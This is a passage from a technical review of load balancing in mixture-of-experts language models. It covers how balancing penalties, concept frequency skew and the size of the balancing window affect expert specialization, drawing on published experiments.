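Hernanz used further runs with loss-free balancing to trace the problem to the part that token vectors share. At the first router, the average cosine similarity between two tokens' vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, was about 0.4 under Muon and 0.07 under AdamW. Subtracting the average vector from the router's input reduced the busiest expert's early load from about 4 times an equal share to about 1.1 times, and changed the prediction loss by less than 0.003 after 3,000 steps. Much of the router's preference for the busiest expert was therefore unnecessary for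 prediction. The overload had also done little harm to prediction in these small models, where the balancing bias was already working to correct it.

A similar idea has worked in fine-tuning. *TuckA* (2025) reports balanced loads without a penalty when the router's rows start in regions where token vectors are common, instead of at random positions.

Better-conditioned training therefore leaves less imbalance for a penalty to correct, but the evidence doesn't support dropping balancing altogether. Even with Muon, Hernanz's unbalanced runs used the equivalent of about half their experts. Most of the leading open models of 2026 combine Muon with some form of balancing, according to Hernanz's survey of their technical reports, and experts still collapsed while some of them were being developed. This happened in early runs of Trinity Large, which trains with Muon. It also happened in preliminary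 runs of Laguna M.1, where experts collapsed one layer after another despite a balancing penalty, starting after about 450 billion tokens.

### A free router does not necessarily find concepts

If equal use forces concepts to share experts, removing that pressure might let them separate. *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner, 2023) provides a simple test of this with image classifiers. Its models weight the outputs of all the experts instead of selecting the top k, but the router can still give some experts almost no weight.

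A model with five experts and no balancing penalty was trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ten digits would allow two per expert, but the model used only three of its experts. A second model, with six experts, was trained on six of the digits and six kinds of clothing from another dataset, FashionMNIST. One of its experts handled both clothing and digits, although the two kinds of image look very different.

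These odd divisions were worse for accuracy than a division into fixed pairs of digits. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained five experts on such pairs, including 0 with 7 and 1 with 9, and then trained a router to choose among them, which it learned to do without difficulty. They froze this router and another from ordinary training, and trained new experts under each. Average test error was 8% with the fixed pairs and 12% with the division from ordinary training. On the combined dataset, the errors were 10% and 15%. The router could represent a better division, but ordinary training settled early on a worse one and reinforced it.

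A 0 and a 7 don't form an obvious concept, though Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the fixed pairs "intuitive". The improvement may have come from using all five experts rather than from giving each a more meaningful task. The experiment is therefore better evidence against leaving the router unconstrained than for concept-aligned experts.

They also tried the importance penalty with 20 experts on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 equally common classes. Judging by the entropy of the router's weights, the penalty raised usage from about 2 effective experts to about 16. The router's choice of expert then carried much more information about an image's class (4.2 bits instead of 1.0), partly because a choice between two experts can't carry more than one bit. The error rate nevertheless rose slightly, from 46.0% to 48.3%. Here balancing tied the experts more closely to recognizable classes,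 though the equally common classes helped. With 15 experts on the ten digits of MNIST, the same penalty put all 15 to use, so it must have split some digits among several experts.

### Starved experts and rarely used ones

An expert with a low load may be undertrained, or it may specialize in a rare concept. Disabling the expert helps distinguish the two cases. Disabling an undertrained expert should barely change the model's predictions, while disabling a specialist should make them worse on the few tokens it handles.

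He et al. ran a version of this test on two trained models, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, in which a few experts received much of the load. When they removed the least-used quarter of the experts, performance fell by more than 10%. They conclude that rarely used experts hold knowledge that the popular ones lack. Part of the drop may have occurred because the removed experts' tokens went to experts that had not trained on them. Even so, low load was clearly a poor reason to treat an expert as useless.

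He and colleagues responded with a fine-tuning method that pushes rarely used experts further toward inactivity instead of equalizing the loads. It keeps two experts running on every token to supply what the others would have contributed. The method beat earlier fine-tuning methods by an average of more than 2.5% on mathematics and commonsense questions. Muennighoff and colleagues also saw merit in letting some experts run more often than others, or even always, if the model learns to use them that way.

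Even experts with a normal load may contribute little. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) used loss-free balancing to train a model with 60 billion parameters and 768 experts per layer. The load statistics eventually looked healthy, but in the lower layers the experts' weights shrank to about a tenth of those in higher layers. Switching off every routed expert in an affected layer barely changed the model's quality. These experts were receiving tokens but almost no gradient, because later layers had stopped relying on their output. Li, Jin and colleagues describe another failure that load statistics don't reveal, in which experts receive equal shares of tokens but learn largely redundant functions.

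Jin and colleagues found that how a layer's experts develop can depend on the first few thousand training steps. In a model with 180 billion parameters, they also trained the first MoE layer to predict the next token directly for 4,000 of the 135,000 steps. The experts' weights no longer collapsed, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 2.8 points. Load balance improved too, although the extra loss had no term for load.

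## What equal shares imply when concepts differ in frequency

If all concepts were equally common, a layer with enough experts could give each concept its own expert and still balance the load. In practice, how much these two goals conflict depends on how much concepts differ in frequency.

### How skewed the frequencies are

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a body of text, but words are easy to count. In the Brown Corpus, a sample of about a million words of American English, "the" makes up nearly 7% of the text and "of" about half as much. This roughly follows Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. In English, 0.3% of the different words account for half of all the words people use, according to *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech*. The law is only approximate. *Large-Scale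 Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions of it on more than 30,000 texts, and one version passed a statistical test on more than 40% of them.

Words are a crude stand-in for concepts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide a somewhat better one. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few units, called latents, chosen from many thousands. Many latents respond to something a person can recognize, and researchers can count how often each one fires.

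Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the latents of openly available SAEs by how often they fired and fitted a variant of Zipf's law:

frequency of the latent at rank r ∝ 1 / (r + β)^α

The fit was close (R² = 0.982, where 1 is perfect). For vectors from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, α was about 1, as in the plain law, and β was about 6.8. The offset β flattens the top of the ranking, so the most common latent fires only about 1.1 times as often as the second, rather than twice as often as under the plain law. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) found exponents of 1.0 to 1.2 for three SAEs of different sizes on Google's Gemma-2-2b. In both studies, the rarest latents fired less often than the curve predicts.

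The evidence on the most common latents is less consistent. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, studied models that search for documents instead of writing text. The frequencies of these models' SAE latents were also roughly Zipfian, but a pronounced group at the top fired in a very large share of documents. Some very common latents in language models have a clear function, though not one that most people would call a concept. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes 21 latents in a model's final layer that each fired on more than 10% of tokens. Each raised or lowered the chances of a large set of next tokens that began with the same letter.

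These counts don't translate directly into loads. An SAE usually activates dozens of latents on each token, whereas a router with k = 1 puts each token in exactly one group. SAE training may also exaggerate the skew. Ayonrinde suggests that latents with an early lead get more training signal and so become useful for more tokens. A similar feedback loop leads routers toward collapse. Still, both words and latents differ widely in frequency, and I know of no measurement that points to equal frequencies.

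### Four concepts and four experts

Suppose a text contains four concepts, A to D, that account for 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% of its tokens, and a layer sends each token to one of four experts (k = 1). With equal loads, each expert processes 25% of the tokens. The table compares using one expert per concept with two of the ways to make the loads exactly equal.

| Expert | One expert per concept | Equal loads, B, C and D kept whole | Equal loads, A split as little as possible |
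|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% A | 25% A | 25% A |
| 2 | 20% B | 25% A | 25% A |
| 3 | 7% C | 20% B, 5% A | 20% A, 3% D, 2% C |
| 4 | 3% D | 15% A, 7% C, 3% D | 20% B, 5% C |

Every equal arrangement splits A across at least three experts. Only A is common enough to fill an expert by itself, and it can fill at most two, so at least two of the four experts must mix concepts. This affects the rare concepts most. When C and D stay whole, they share an expert that gets 60% of its tokens from A.

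A balancing penalty doesn't enforce equal loads, but it does charge for unequal ones. If the router puts nearly all of each token's weight on the chosen expert, the Switch loss before weighting is the number of experts times the sum of the squared loads. For one expert per concept, this is

4 × (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.0049 + 0.0009) ≈ 2.14

compared with 1 for equal loads. At the usual weight of 0.01, the aligned arrangement costs an extra 0.011 per layer. Training adds this to the prediction loss, so the aligned arrangement has the lower total if it improves prediction by more than 0.011. That is a modest hurdle. The tighter capacity limit that Fedus and colleagues tried changed the prediction loss by slightly less than this, and the threshold routing of Sun and colleagues changed it by about six times as much. A soft penalty can therefore lose to a useful specialization, while a strict quota cannot.

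Training does not compare the totals of finished arrangements, however. It adjusts the router bit by bit, and the gradient treats the current loads as constants. From the aligned arrangement, moving one token of A from expert 1 to expert 4 is then worth

0.01 × 4 × (0.70 − 0.03) ≈ 0.027

to the penalty, measured in prediction loss on that token. If expert 4 has seen only D, it will probably predict many A tokens worse by more than this, and they will stay where they are. Tokens for which the choice of expert barely matters, which were the majority in the tests by Yoon and colleagues, can move more cheaply. Once some A tokens have moved, expert 4 starts learning to handle A, which makes the next ones cheaper to move.

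Alignment between experts and concepts is easier to maintain than to reach, because the load-balancing penalty pushes only weakly on tokens that the router assigns with high confidence, and routers are usually much less confident early in training.

### A thousand concepts and 64 experts

Balancing caused all of the merging in the small example, but it would cause only some of it in a real layer, where concepts far outnumber experts and some would have to merge anyway.

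If 1,000 concepts follow Zipf's law exactly, the concept at rank r accounts for 1/(7.49 r) of the tokens, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 is about 7.49. With 64 experts and k = 1, an equal share is 1.56% of the tokens. Eight concepts exceed that share, since the most common has 13.4%, the eighth 1.67% and the ninth 1.48%. Together these eight make up 36% of the tokens and fill about 23 experts, and the most common concept alone fills more than eight. The other 992 concepts have to fit into the remaining 41 experts, at an average of about 24 each. The ninth concept nearly fills an expert, while about 110 of the rarest ones fit into one.

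Without a balance requirement, the layer could give each of the eight common concepts its own expert and spread the other 992 over the remaining 56 experts, or about 18 each. Equal use raises that average to about 24 and splits the eight common concepts across experts. Keeping each common concept in one expert gives a Switch loss of about 2.2 if the other experts have equal loads. At a weight of 0.01, this again adds about 0.012 per layer to the training loss, compared with perfect balance.

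Balancing also affects which concepts share an expert. Without it, a router could group related concepts regardless of how many tokens they have. Under equal use, the concepts in each expert must also add up to 1.56% of the tokens. If all medical concepts made up 3% of the tokens, they would need about two experts. If they made up 0.5%, their expert would have to take two thirds of its tokens from other subjects.

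These results depend heavily on the few most common concepts. Suppose the frequencies follow Ayonrinde's flatter curve, with β = 6.8, instead of the plain law. The most common concept then has only 2.6% of the tokens, and six concepts exceed an equal share. These six fill about 8 experts, compared with 23 experts for the concepts above an equal share under the plain law. The remaining concepts average about 18 per expert, compared with 17 if each of the six had a single expert, so equal use adds almost no merging. This is only an illustration, since Ayonrinde fitted the curve to latents that fire together, but it shows that the conflict could be large or small depending on the frequencies of the most common concepts, where the evidence is least consistent.

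Counting finer concepts also makes balancing matter less. With 12 million concepts under the plain law, only three would exceed an expert's equal share, and the other experts would each have to handle more than 200,000 concepts.

### More experts, or more experts per token

Adding experts reduces merging but increases splitting, because each expert's equal share gets smaller. The table shows this for the same 1,000 concepts under the plain law.

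| Experts | Equal share | Concepts above it | Experts they fill | Other concepts per remaining expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.56% | 8 | 23 | 24 |
| 256 | 0.39% | 34 | 141 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 133 | 731 | 3 |

With 1,000 experts, every concept could have its own, but equal use assigns 731 experts to the 133 most common concepts and leaves the other 867 concepts to share 269. Giving each concept its own expert would raise the Switch loss to about 29. At a weight of 0.01, that adds 0.28 per layer compared with equal use, 25 times the increase in the example with four concepts.

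*Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021) reports a version of this problem with a fixed table that replaces the learned router. The table assigns each vocabulary entry to one expert, so no entry can be split. To even out the loads, the researchers assigned entries from most to least frequent, each to the expert with the lightest load so far. The loads were still unequal because some entries alone exceeded one expert's equal share of tokens. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) reports that such tables become less balanced as the number of experts grows.

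Splitting can also happen without any pressure toward equal use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest SAE's single latent for San Francisco split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The paper also checks whether hundreds of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own latents. A concept's chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use, which was about 12 million in the largest SAE. Common concepts thus split while rare ones still had no latent of their own, even though SAEs don't normally have a load-balancing penalty. Finding several experts that handle the same concept therefore doesn't by itself show that balancing caused the split.

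Running more experts per token, by contrast, raises the share of tokens each expert processes. With 64 experts and k = 8, each expert in a balanced layer processes 12.5% of all tokens. A concept can then send all its tokens to the same eight experts without overloading them, as long as it accounts for no more than 12.5% of tokens. Only the most common of the 1,000 concepts, at 13.4%, has to spread its tokens over more than eight experts.

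But an expert that must process 12.5% of all tokens is harder to fill with a single concept. Under equal loads, up to 20 of the 64 experts could be pure with k = 1, but at most eight could be with k = 8, and all of them would serve the most common concept. If every concept used a fixed set of eight experts, the average expert would serve 125 concepts. The combination of experts could still identify the concept, because there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 experts from 64. A layer with a large k might therefore separate concepts well even though few of its individual experts match one.

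### Forcing equal use on an SAE

Ayonrinde tested equal use directly, though on SAE latents instead of experts. In one design, each latent takes a fixed quota of tokens, as experts do in expert-choice routing. Quotas that followed Zipf's law did better than equal quotas by more than 10% on "loss recovered", which measures how much of the language model's prediction quality remains when the SAE's output replaces the original vectors.

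This is evidence that equal use can be harmful when each unit represents one thing. It probably overstates the harm for experts, because an expert is a network that can process several concepts in different ways, while a latent contributes a single fixed direction. The training recipe may also have favored the Zipf quotas, because it applied quotas to SAEs that had already trained without them, and the latents' frequencies had probably become unequal by then.

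### Six sources and sixteen experts

Candocia and colleagues tested balancing on actual mixtures of experts, using artificial data. Each data point came from one of six sources, which stand in for concepts with known frequencies. Each source drew inputs from its own Gaussian cluster, a round cloud of points in ten dimensions, and turned them into outputs with its own linear rule plus some noise.

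Each run trained 16 linear experts on 10,000 points, and each setting had 20 runs. In one version, the six sources were equally common. In the other, they supplied about 39%, 26%, 17%, 11%, 7% and 0.0001% of the data. The penalty was a weight from 0 to 1 multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the router's average usage and equal usage. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. A run succeeded if the KL divergence between the true and fitted distributions was at most 0.02 on new data at each of the last three checks.

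| | Equal sources | Skewed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Effective experts if each source had one | 6 | 3.79 |
| Effective experts, no penalty | 6.09 | 3.82 |
| Effective experts, penalty weight 0.1 | about 7.0 | about 5.4 |
| Success rate, no penalty | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Success rate, penalty weight 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Success rate, penalty weight 0.4 or more | 0.25–0.45 | 0.25–0.45 |

Without a penalty, usage matched the sources' frequencies almost exactly, even when they were unequal. A weak penalty spread usage without reducing the success rate, much as the small cost in the four-concept example suggests. Strong penalties caused most runs to fail, even when the sources were equally common.

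When experts were pruned without retraining, models trained with no load-balancing penalty needed only about six experts to reach their best accuracy, while strongly balanced models needed nearly all 16.

The experiment has 16 experts for six sources, so it tests splitting a source among experts, not forcing one expert to serve several sources. Equal use did not make failure inevitable. If all six sources were equally common, with three experts sharing each of four sources and two sharing each of the other two, the layer would have about 15.4 effective experts, and none would have to serve two sources. The failures more likely occurred because training had difficulty finding such an arrangement. Candocia and colleagues limit their conclusion to the amount of training they tried.

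Rare sources can be hard to learn even without balancing. In a separate set of runs with 2 to 50 sources, one expert per source was seldom enough when there were many sources. Success became common only at around m log m experts for m sources. The router's centers started at randomly chosen inputs, and each source needed at least one center nearby, which is less likely for a rare source. With 16 random starts, a source that supplies 3% of the data has only a 39% chance of getting one. When the clusters were far apart, a center that started in one cluster could not move to another.

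The skewed version provides little evidence about how balancing affects rare concepts. Its rarest source would supply an average of 0.01 points in a training set of 10,000, so in practice the models learned five sources, all fairly common. The clusters were also well separated, the router had the right mathematical form to recognize them, and every expert could contribute to every output, unlike in top-k routing.

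Linear experts are a further limitation, because their success rates may not carry over to the networks in a language model. In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) trained four experts on a classification task with four equally common clusters, sending each input to one expert. Linear experts could in principle have solved the task perfectly, but training failed to find the solution, and the router did not recover the clusters. When the experts were small nonlinear networks, it did. The type of expert can therefore determine whether specialization emerges at all. The experiment did not test the conflict between balance and specialization, because with equally common clusters, having one expert per cluster also balances the load perfectly.

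## How the number of tokens over which balance is measured affects specialization

In the examples so far, equal use has meant equal use over all of the text. Training measures load over a much smaller set of tokens, called the balancing window. A small window often covers only one subject, and balancing load within it spreads that subject across every expert.

### Why a small window spreads code over every expert

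A single training step processes a global batch, which may contain 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens. This is too large for one GPU, so developers split it into micro-batches, process them in parallel on many GPUs, and combine the results before updating the model. For a large model, a micro-batch often holds only one or a few sequences. Developers also tend to fill each sequence with documents from a single source, so a whole micro-batch may consist of code.

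Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, pointed out that most open training libraries computed the Switch loss separately for each micro-batch and then averaged the results:

L_micro = (1/M) Σⱼ [ N Σᵢ fᵢʲ · Pᵢʲ ]

Here M is the number of micro-batches, and fᵢʲ and Pᵢʲ are expert i's load and average router weight in micro-batch j. Each micro-batch's penalty uses only its own loads, so training pushes toward even use of the experts within every micro-batch.

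Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 1, and one micro-batch contains code and another of the same size contains fiction. The router sends code to experts 1 and 2 and fiction to experts 3 and 4, and it puts nearly all of each token's weight on the chosen expert.

| Window | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Switch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code micro-batch | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
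| Fiction micro-batch | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Both together | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |

With micro-batch balancing, the penalty is twice what it would be if each micro-batch used the experts evenly, although the four experts do equal amounts of work overall. For a code token with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the weighted average load in the earlier gradient formula is 0.4 within the micro-batch, so the penalty lowers the scores of the two code experts and raises those of the two fiction experts. The penalty has no effect on the token if balance is measured over both micro-batches, because every load is then 0.25.

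Window size matters most for concepts that are common in some documents and absent from others. Commas occur at a similar rate almost everywhere, so an expert for commas would have about the same load in a small window as in a large one. This fits Qiu and colleagues' observation that earlier models showed some specialization by token but hardly any by domain.

### Sharing the counts

To balance over the global batch, Qiu and colleagues replaced each micro-batch's own loads with the loads over all micro-batches, f̄ᵢ:

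L_global = N Σᵢ f̄ᵢ · P̄ᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ [ N Σᵢ f̄ᵢ · Pᵢʲ ]

P̄ᵢ is the average router weight over the global batch. The two forms are equal because P̄ᵢ is the average of the Pᵢʲ. Each GPU can therefore keep its own router weights and share only its token counts, one number per expert in each layer. An earlier model, *GRIN* (2024), used the same synchronization, but Qiu and colleagues note that its developers did not test the effect separately.

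Synchronization alone is not enough when there are too few GPUs to process the global batch at once. The GPUs then work through several rounds of micro-batches before each update, a practice known as gradient accumulation. For this case, Qiu and colleagues added a buffer:

1. At the start of a training step, set every expert's count in the buffer to zero.
2. After each round, add up the counts from all GPUs and add the totals to the buffer.
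3. Compute the loads from the buffer and use them in that round's penalty.
4. After the last round, update the model and clear the buffer.

The result is an approximation because, as Tao and colleagues point out, the first round's penalty uses only that round's counts, and training does not correct the penalty's gradient when later counts arrive. An exact version would have to hold every round in memory until the end, route all the tokens once beforehand, or use counts from an earlier step.

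### What wider windows did for prediction

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters. The smallest had 64 experts per layer, and the others had 160. All used k = 4 plus four shared experts, and none dropped tokens. The table shows the narrowest and widest windows in each main comparison. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model and training tokens | Window (sequences) | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
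|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B, 120 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5 | 15.3 |
| 3.4B, 400 billion | 4 | 7.347 | 49.0 | 21.3 |
| | 512 | 7.198 | 49.8 | 25.4 |
| 15B, 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0 | 48.1 |
| | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8 | 54.3 |
| 43B, 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0 | 42.1 |
| | 128, with buffer | 5.779 | 57.3 | 46.3 |

Perplexity fell by 1.4% to 3.0%. The benchmark scores also rose, but they are noisier. In its longer run, for example, the smallest model scored 28.8 on GSM8K with a window of 128 and 25.4 with a window of 512.

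In the same run, the gains leveled off at around 128 sequences, or roughly 524,000 tokens. Widening the window from 2 sequences to 512 lowered perplexity by 0.185, and about nine tenths of that improvement came from the first 128 sequences. With the buffer, a window of 128 did as well as one of 512. The test texts covered only eight broad categories, such as code, Chinese law and English literature, so the gains may not level off at 128 for rarer subjects.

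A wider window includes more kinds of text, and it also includes more tokens, which make the estimate of each expert's load less noisy. Either could explain the improvement. To separate the two explanations, Qiu and colleagues collected the routing choices from every GPU and computed the loads from a random sample of tokens the size of one micro-batch. This sample had the same mix of text as the global batch.

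| Tokens used to compute loads | Perplexity, 120 billion training tokens | Perplexity, 400 billion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One micro-batch | 8.167 | 7.383 |
| Random sample of the same size | 8.041 | 7.214 |
| Global window | 8.038 | 7.198 |

The random sample recovered 98% of the improvement in the shorter run and 91% in the longer one. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from variety, as expected if narrow windows do harm by spreading each subject over all the experts.

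Weakening the penalty did not lower perplexity as much as widening the window did. With a window of 4, Qiu and colleagues cut the penalty's weight from 0.008 to 0.004 and then to 0.001, but perplexity never fell below 8.154, compared with 8.038 for the wide window at the original weight. A weaker penalty still discourages experts from specializing by domain, and it does less to prevent harmful imbalance.

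The number of tokens over which balance is measured matters from early in training. When Qiu and colleagues switched from measuring balance over 2 sequences to 512 after a tenth of the training steps, the final perplexity was 7.283, and the model achieved only a little over half of the improvement that came from using 512 throughout. Switching halfway gave 7.322. A model that used 512 sequences for the first half of training and 2 for the second ended at 7.373, barely better than a model that used 2 throughout.

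Slightly earlier, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reported that balancing over each batch instead of each sequence lowered validation loss from 2.258 to 2.253 in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 2.085 to 2.080 in one with 3 billion. This drop of 0.005 is much smaller than the gap of more than 0.02 that Qiu and colleagues saw in their longer run. The two teams used different models and data, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

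DeepSeek's results also help separate the effect of the window from that of the balancing method. Loss-free balancing reached the same losses as a batch-wide penalty in both models. Qiu and colleagues found that loss-free balancing also performed worse with a narrow window, with a perplexity of 8.521 when balance was measured over 4 sequences and 8.080 over 512.

Balancing over the global batch slows training because the router can still overload an expert within a micro-batch, leaving other GPUs waiting. In the 43-billion-parameter model, each training step took 1.64 seconds instead of 1.55. Communication accounted for about one percentage point of this 5.8% slowdown, and local imbalance for most of the rest. Adding back a micro-batch penalty at 1% of the main penalty's weight cut the time to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. DeepSeek-V3 has a similar safeguard,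 a very weak penalty for imbalance within each sequence.

### Did domain experts appear?

Qiu and colleagues also measured how often the router selected each expert for different kinds of text. With micro-batch balancing, the router selected most experts about equally often on English literature. It selected a few somewhat more often on code and mathematics, but no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15. With global balancing, many experts had frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics.

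Three kinds of Chinese text (instructions, law and literature) shared many of their most-used experts, while code relied on almost entirely different ones. General English had fewer strongly favored experts. Under global balancing, the selected experts received more of the router's total weight. That should make the specialization more stable, because the balancing penalty has little effect on a token whose weight is concentrated on one expert.

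As with the arXiv papers in OLMoE, these frequencies measure the share of a domain's tokens that are routed to an expert, not the share of the expert's tokens that come from that domain. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the specialization more rigorously.

### Ignoring what a batch has in common

Wang and colleagues prove that a balancing penalty can make a router ignore whatever its tokens have in common, and they suggest this may explain the damage done by small windows. As before, c is the part of each token's vector x that all tokens share, so the differences x − c average to zero. The proof uses a simplified penalty, the squared distance between the experts' average softmax weights and equal weights of 1/N.

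If the router's scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, and expert i's weight is roughly

pᵢ(x) ≈ 1/N + (1/N) · (wᵢ · x − the average score over all experts)

where wᵢ is the expert's row in the router. Averaging over the tokens cancels the differences x − c and leaves only the shared part:

penalty ≈ (1/N²) Σᵢ (wᵢ · c − the average of wⱼ · c over all experts)²

This is zero only when every expert gives the shared part the same score.

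In a micro-batch of code, the shared part c includes whatever distinguishes code from other text, which is the information a router needs to send code to code experts. Balancing within that micro-batch trains the router not to use it. A global batch contains other kinds of text, so most of what distinguishes code falls into x − c, which the simplified penalty doesn't suppress. Wang and colleagues add that c changes from one small batch to the next, which could keep the router from settling on informative directions.

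The evidence from trained models supports the first half of this account better than the second. Wang and colleagues found a contrast between DeepSeek-V2-Lite, trained with a penalty, and Moonlight, which has the same architecture but was trained without one. This contrast is similar to the one between gpt-oss-20b and Trinity Mini described earlier. In each pair, only the router trained with a penalty appeared to suppress a direction that its token vectors shared. However, the model with the penalty used the AdamW optimizer in both pairs, while the other used Muon, so the optimizer could be responsible. Loss-free balancing also might not need suppression, because the shared part of the token vectors adds a fixed amount to each expert's score, which a bias can cancel directly.

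None of these comparisons varied the window. Wang and colleagues say only that their result "could provide" an explanation for what Qiu and colleagues observed, and they note that testing how balancing shapes a router would take a comprehensive set of training runs. Their proof is also limited to a router trained only for balance. In a real model, the prediction loss rewards using the shared part when it helps, so they expect the router to weaken that part's influence without removing it.

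They also cite *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) as similar evidence because it found that loss-free balancing worked better with larger batches. But that experiment measured how even the loads were within each group of tokens processed together. A larger group resembles the global batch more closely, so its loads should be more even whether or not the router ignores shared directions.

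### A test with known domains

In ordinary training data, nobody knows which tokens an ideal router would send to which expert. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, built a dataset for which they could approximate this ideal routing. It contains equal amounts of Wikipedia text in each of eight languages with mostly different scripts, including Korean, Hebrew, Thai and Arabic. Their basic model has a single MoE layer with 32 experts and k = 4, so each language can have four experts of its own.

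For comparison, they built a reference router that reserves four experts for each language. They also trained a classifier to identify a token's language without seeing its context, because some tokens, such as digits and punctuation, occur in every language. The best reference router restricted only the half of the tokens that the classifier identified most confidently and let the rest go to any expert. It predicted text better than every learned router they tried. Restricting all tokens to their language's experts did worse than learned routing, which suggests that not every token should be assigned to a domain.

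Falke and colleagues then scored learned routers on two measures:

routing purity = the average, over experts, of the largest share of an expert's tokens that comes from one language

utilization = Σᵢ min(fᵢ, 1/N)

Purity measures what share of an expert's tokens belongs to one domain, which the frequencies from Qiu and colleagues do not show. It counts only the language-specific tokens. An expert that received equal numbers from all eight languages would score 0.125, and one that received only Thai would score 1. Utilization is 1 when all loads are equal.

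The experiments covered 98 versions of the model, varying the balancing method, its strength and the window over which balance was measured, from one sequence to all 64 in the global batch. With a single-sequence window, weakening the penalty raised purity and lowered utilization along an almost straight line, so greater specialization meant less even use of the experts. Wider windows allowed more of both. The size of the window mattered far more than the balancing method. The Switch loss, expert biases, the auction used in BASE layers and a related assignment method all worked well when the window was wide enough. Models with a better combination of purity and utilization also tended to have lower validation loss.

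The result reversed when Falke and colleagues limited how many tokens each expert could process and dropped any tokens over the cap. Purity fell, and strong balancing over a small window gave the best predictions. A wide window lets an expert receive many tokens from one micro-batch, and a local cap discards the excess. Developers who widen the window therefore also need to relax or remove the cap.

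Wider windows also helped in a model with 9.6 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary web text, papers and other data. Falke and colleagues compared windows of 4, 16 and 64 sequences. Utilization was about 0.96 in all three runs, but wider windows lowered validation loss, especially on specialized text such as mathematics and scientific papers. Domain experts should help most on such text, but this is only indirect evidence that the large model's experts specialized. Even the widest window covered less than 3% of the global batch of 2,240 sequences.

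Falke and colleagues expect mixing sources within each sequence to help only a little. Documents in their ordinary training data average 1,650 tokens, so a sequence of 8,192 tokens holds about five documents, from at most about five domains.

### Which models use a wide window

Several open models now measure load over the whole batch. Alibaba's Qwen3 uses a global-batch penalty, according to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek-V3 updates its expert biases at each training step using the load over the whole batch. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) also describes a global-batch penalty, chosen to encourage specialization. *EMO* (2026) reports that its model, which restricts each document to a subset of experts, needed balancing load over many tokens for stable training.

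Not all training software supports the buffered version. NVIDIA's Megatron does, but Olmo-core, the open library that Tao and colleagues described in October 2026, could apply the Switch loss only within a sequence or within one device's micro-batch.

### What a wider window leaves unchanged

As an earlier example showed, the Switch loss can fall below 1, its value for perfect balance, while loads are uneven. Measuring balance over more tokens does not fix this. Tao and colleagues show that with 64 experts and k = 1, the loss could in principle fall to about 0.08 while 48 experts receive no tokens.

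They observed a similar mismatch in a real training run that balanced load within each sequence with a high penalty weight of 0.05. The Switch loss fell by 12%, but the worst overload rose from 2.7 to 6.3 times the average load and predictions got worse. When they restarted from an earlier checkpoint and lowered the weight to 0.005, predictions kept improving and the overload did not grow. They did not test whether a wider window would have helped, but their mathematical argument applies to all windows.

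A wide window also keeps the target of equal shares. If domain d supplies a fraction q_d of all tokens and expert i receives a fraction fᵢᵈ of that domain's assignments, balance over the global batch requires

Σ_d q_d · fᵢᵈ = 1/N for every expert i

Balancing over a micro-batch nearly requires fᵢᵈ = 1/N for each domain separately. The global condition is much looser, but it still restricts rare domains. Under equal loads, each expert processes a fraction k/N of all tokens, so a domain with a smaller share of the tokens cannot fill even one expert.

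In the basic model from Falke and colleagues, k/N is 4/32, or 12.5%, the same as each language's share. They made the languages equally common so that balancing would not conflict with specialization. They also tried seven languages with 32 experts and eight languages with 40, but every language was still common enough to fill its own experts. Their experiments therefore isolate the effect of the window well, but they don't show what happens to rare domains.

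The larger models from Qiu and colleagues have 160 experts and k = 4, so an expert with an equal share processes 2.5% of all tokens. With a global window, the router can send every token on a subject that makes up 0.5% of the text to the same four experts, and a study of selection frequencies would then show perfect specialization. But those tokens would make up at most a fifth of what each of the four experts processed.

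This restriction remains even with a wider window. Chen and colleagues designed φ-balancing to even out usage over the entire data distribution instead of any single batch, but it still aims to give every expert the same share.

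## Whether experts in trained models combine unrelated concepts

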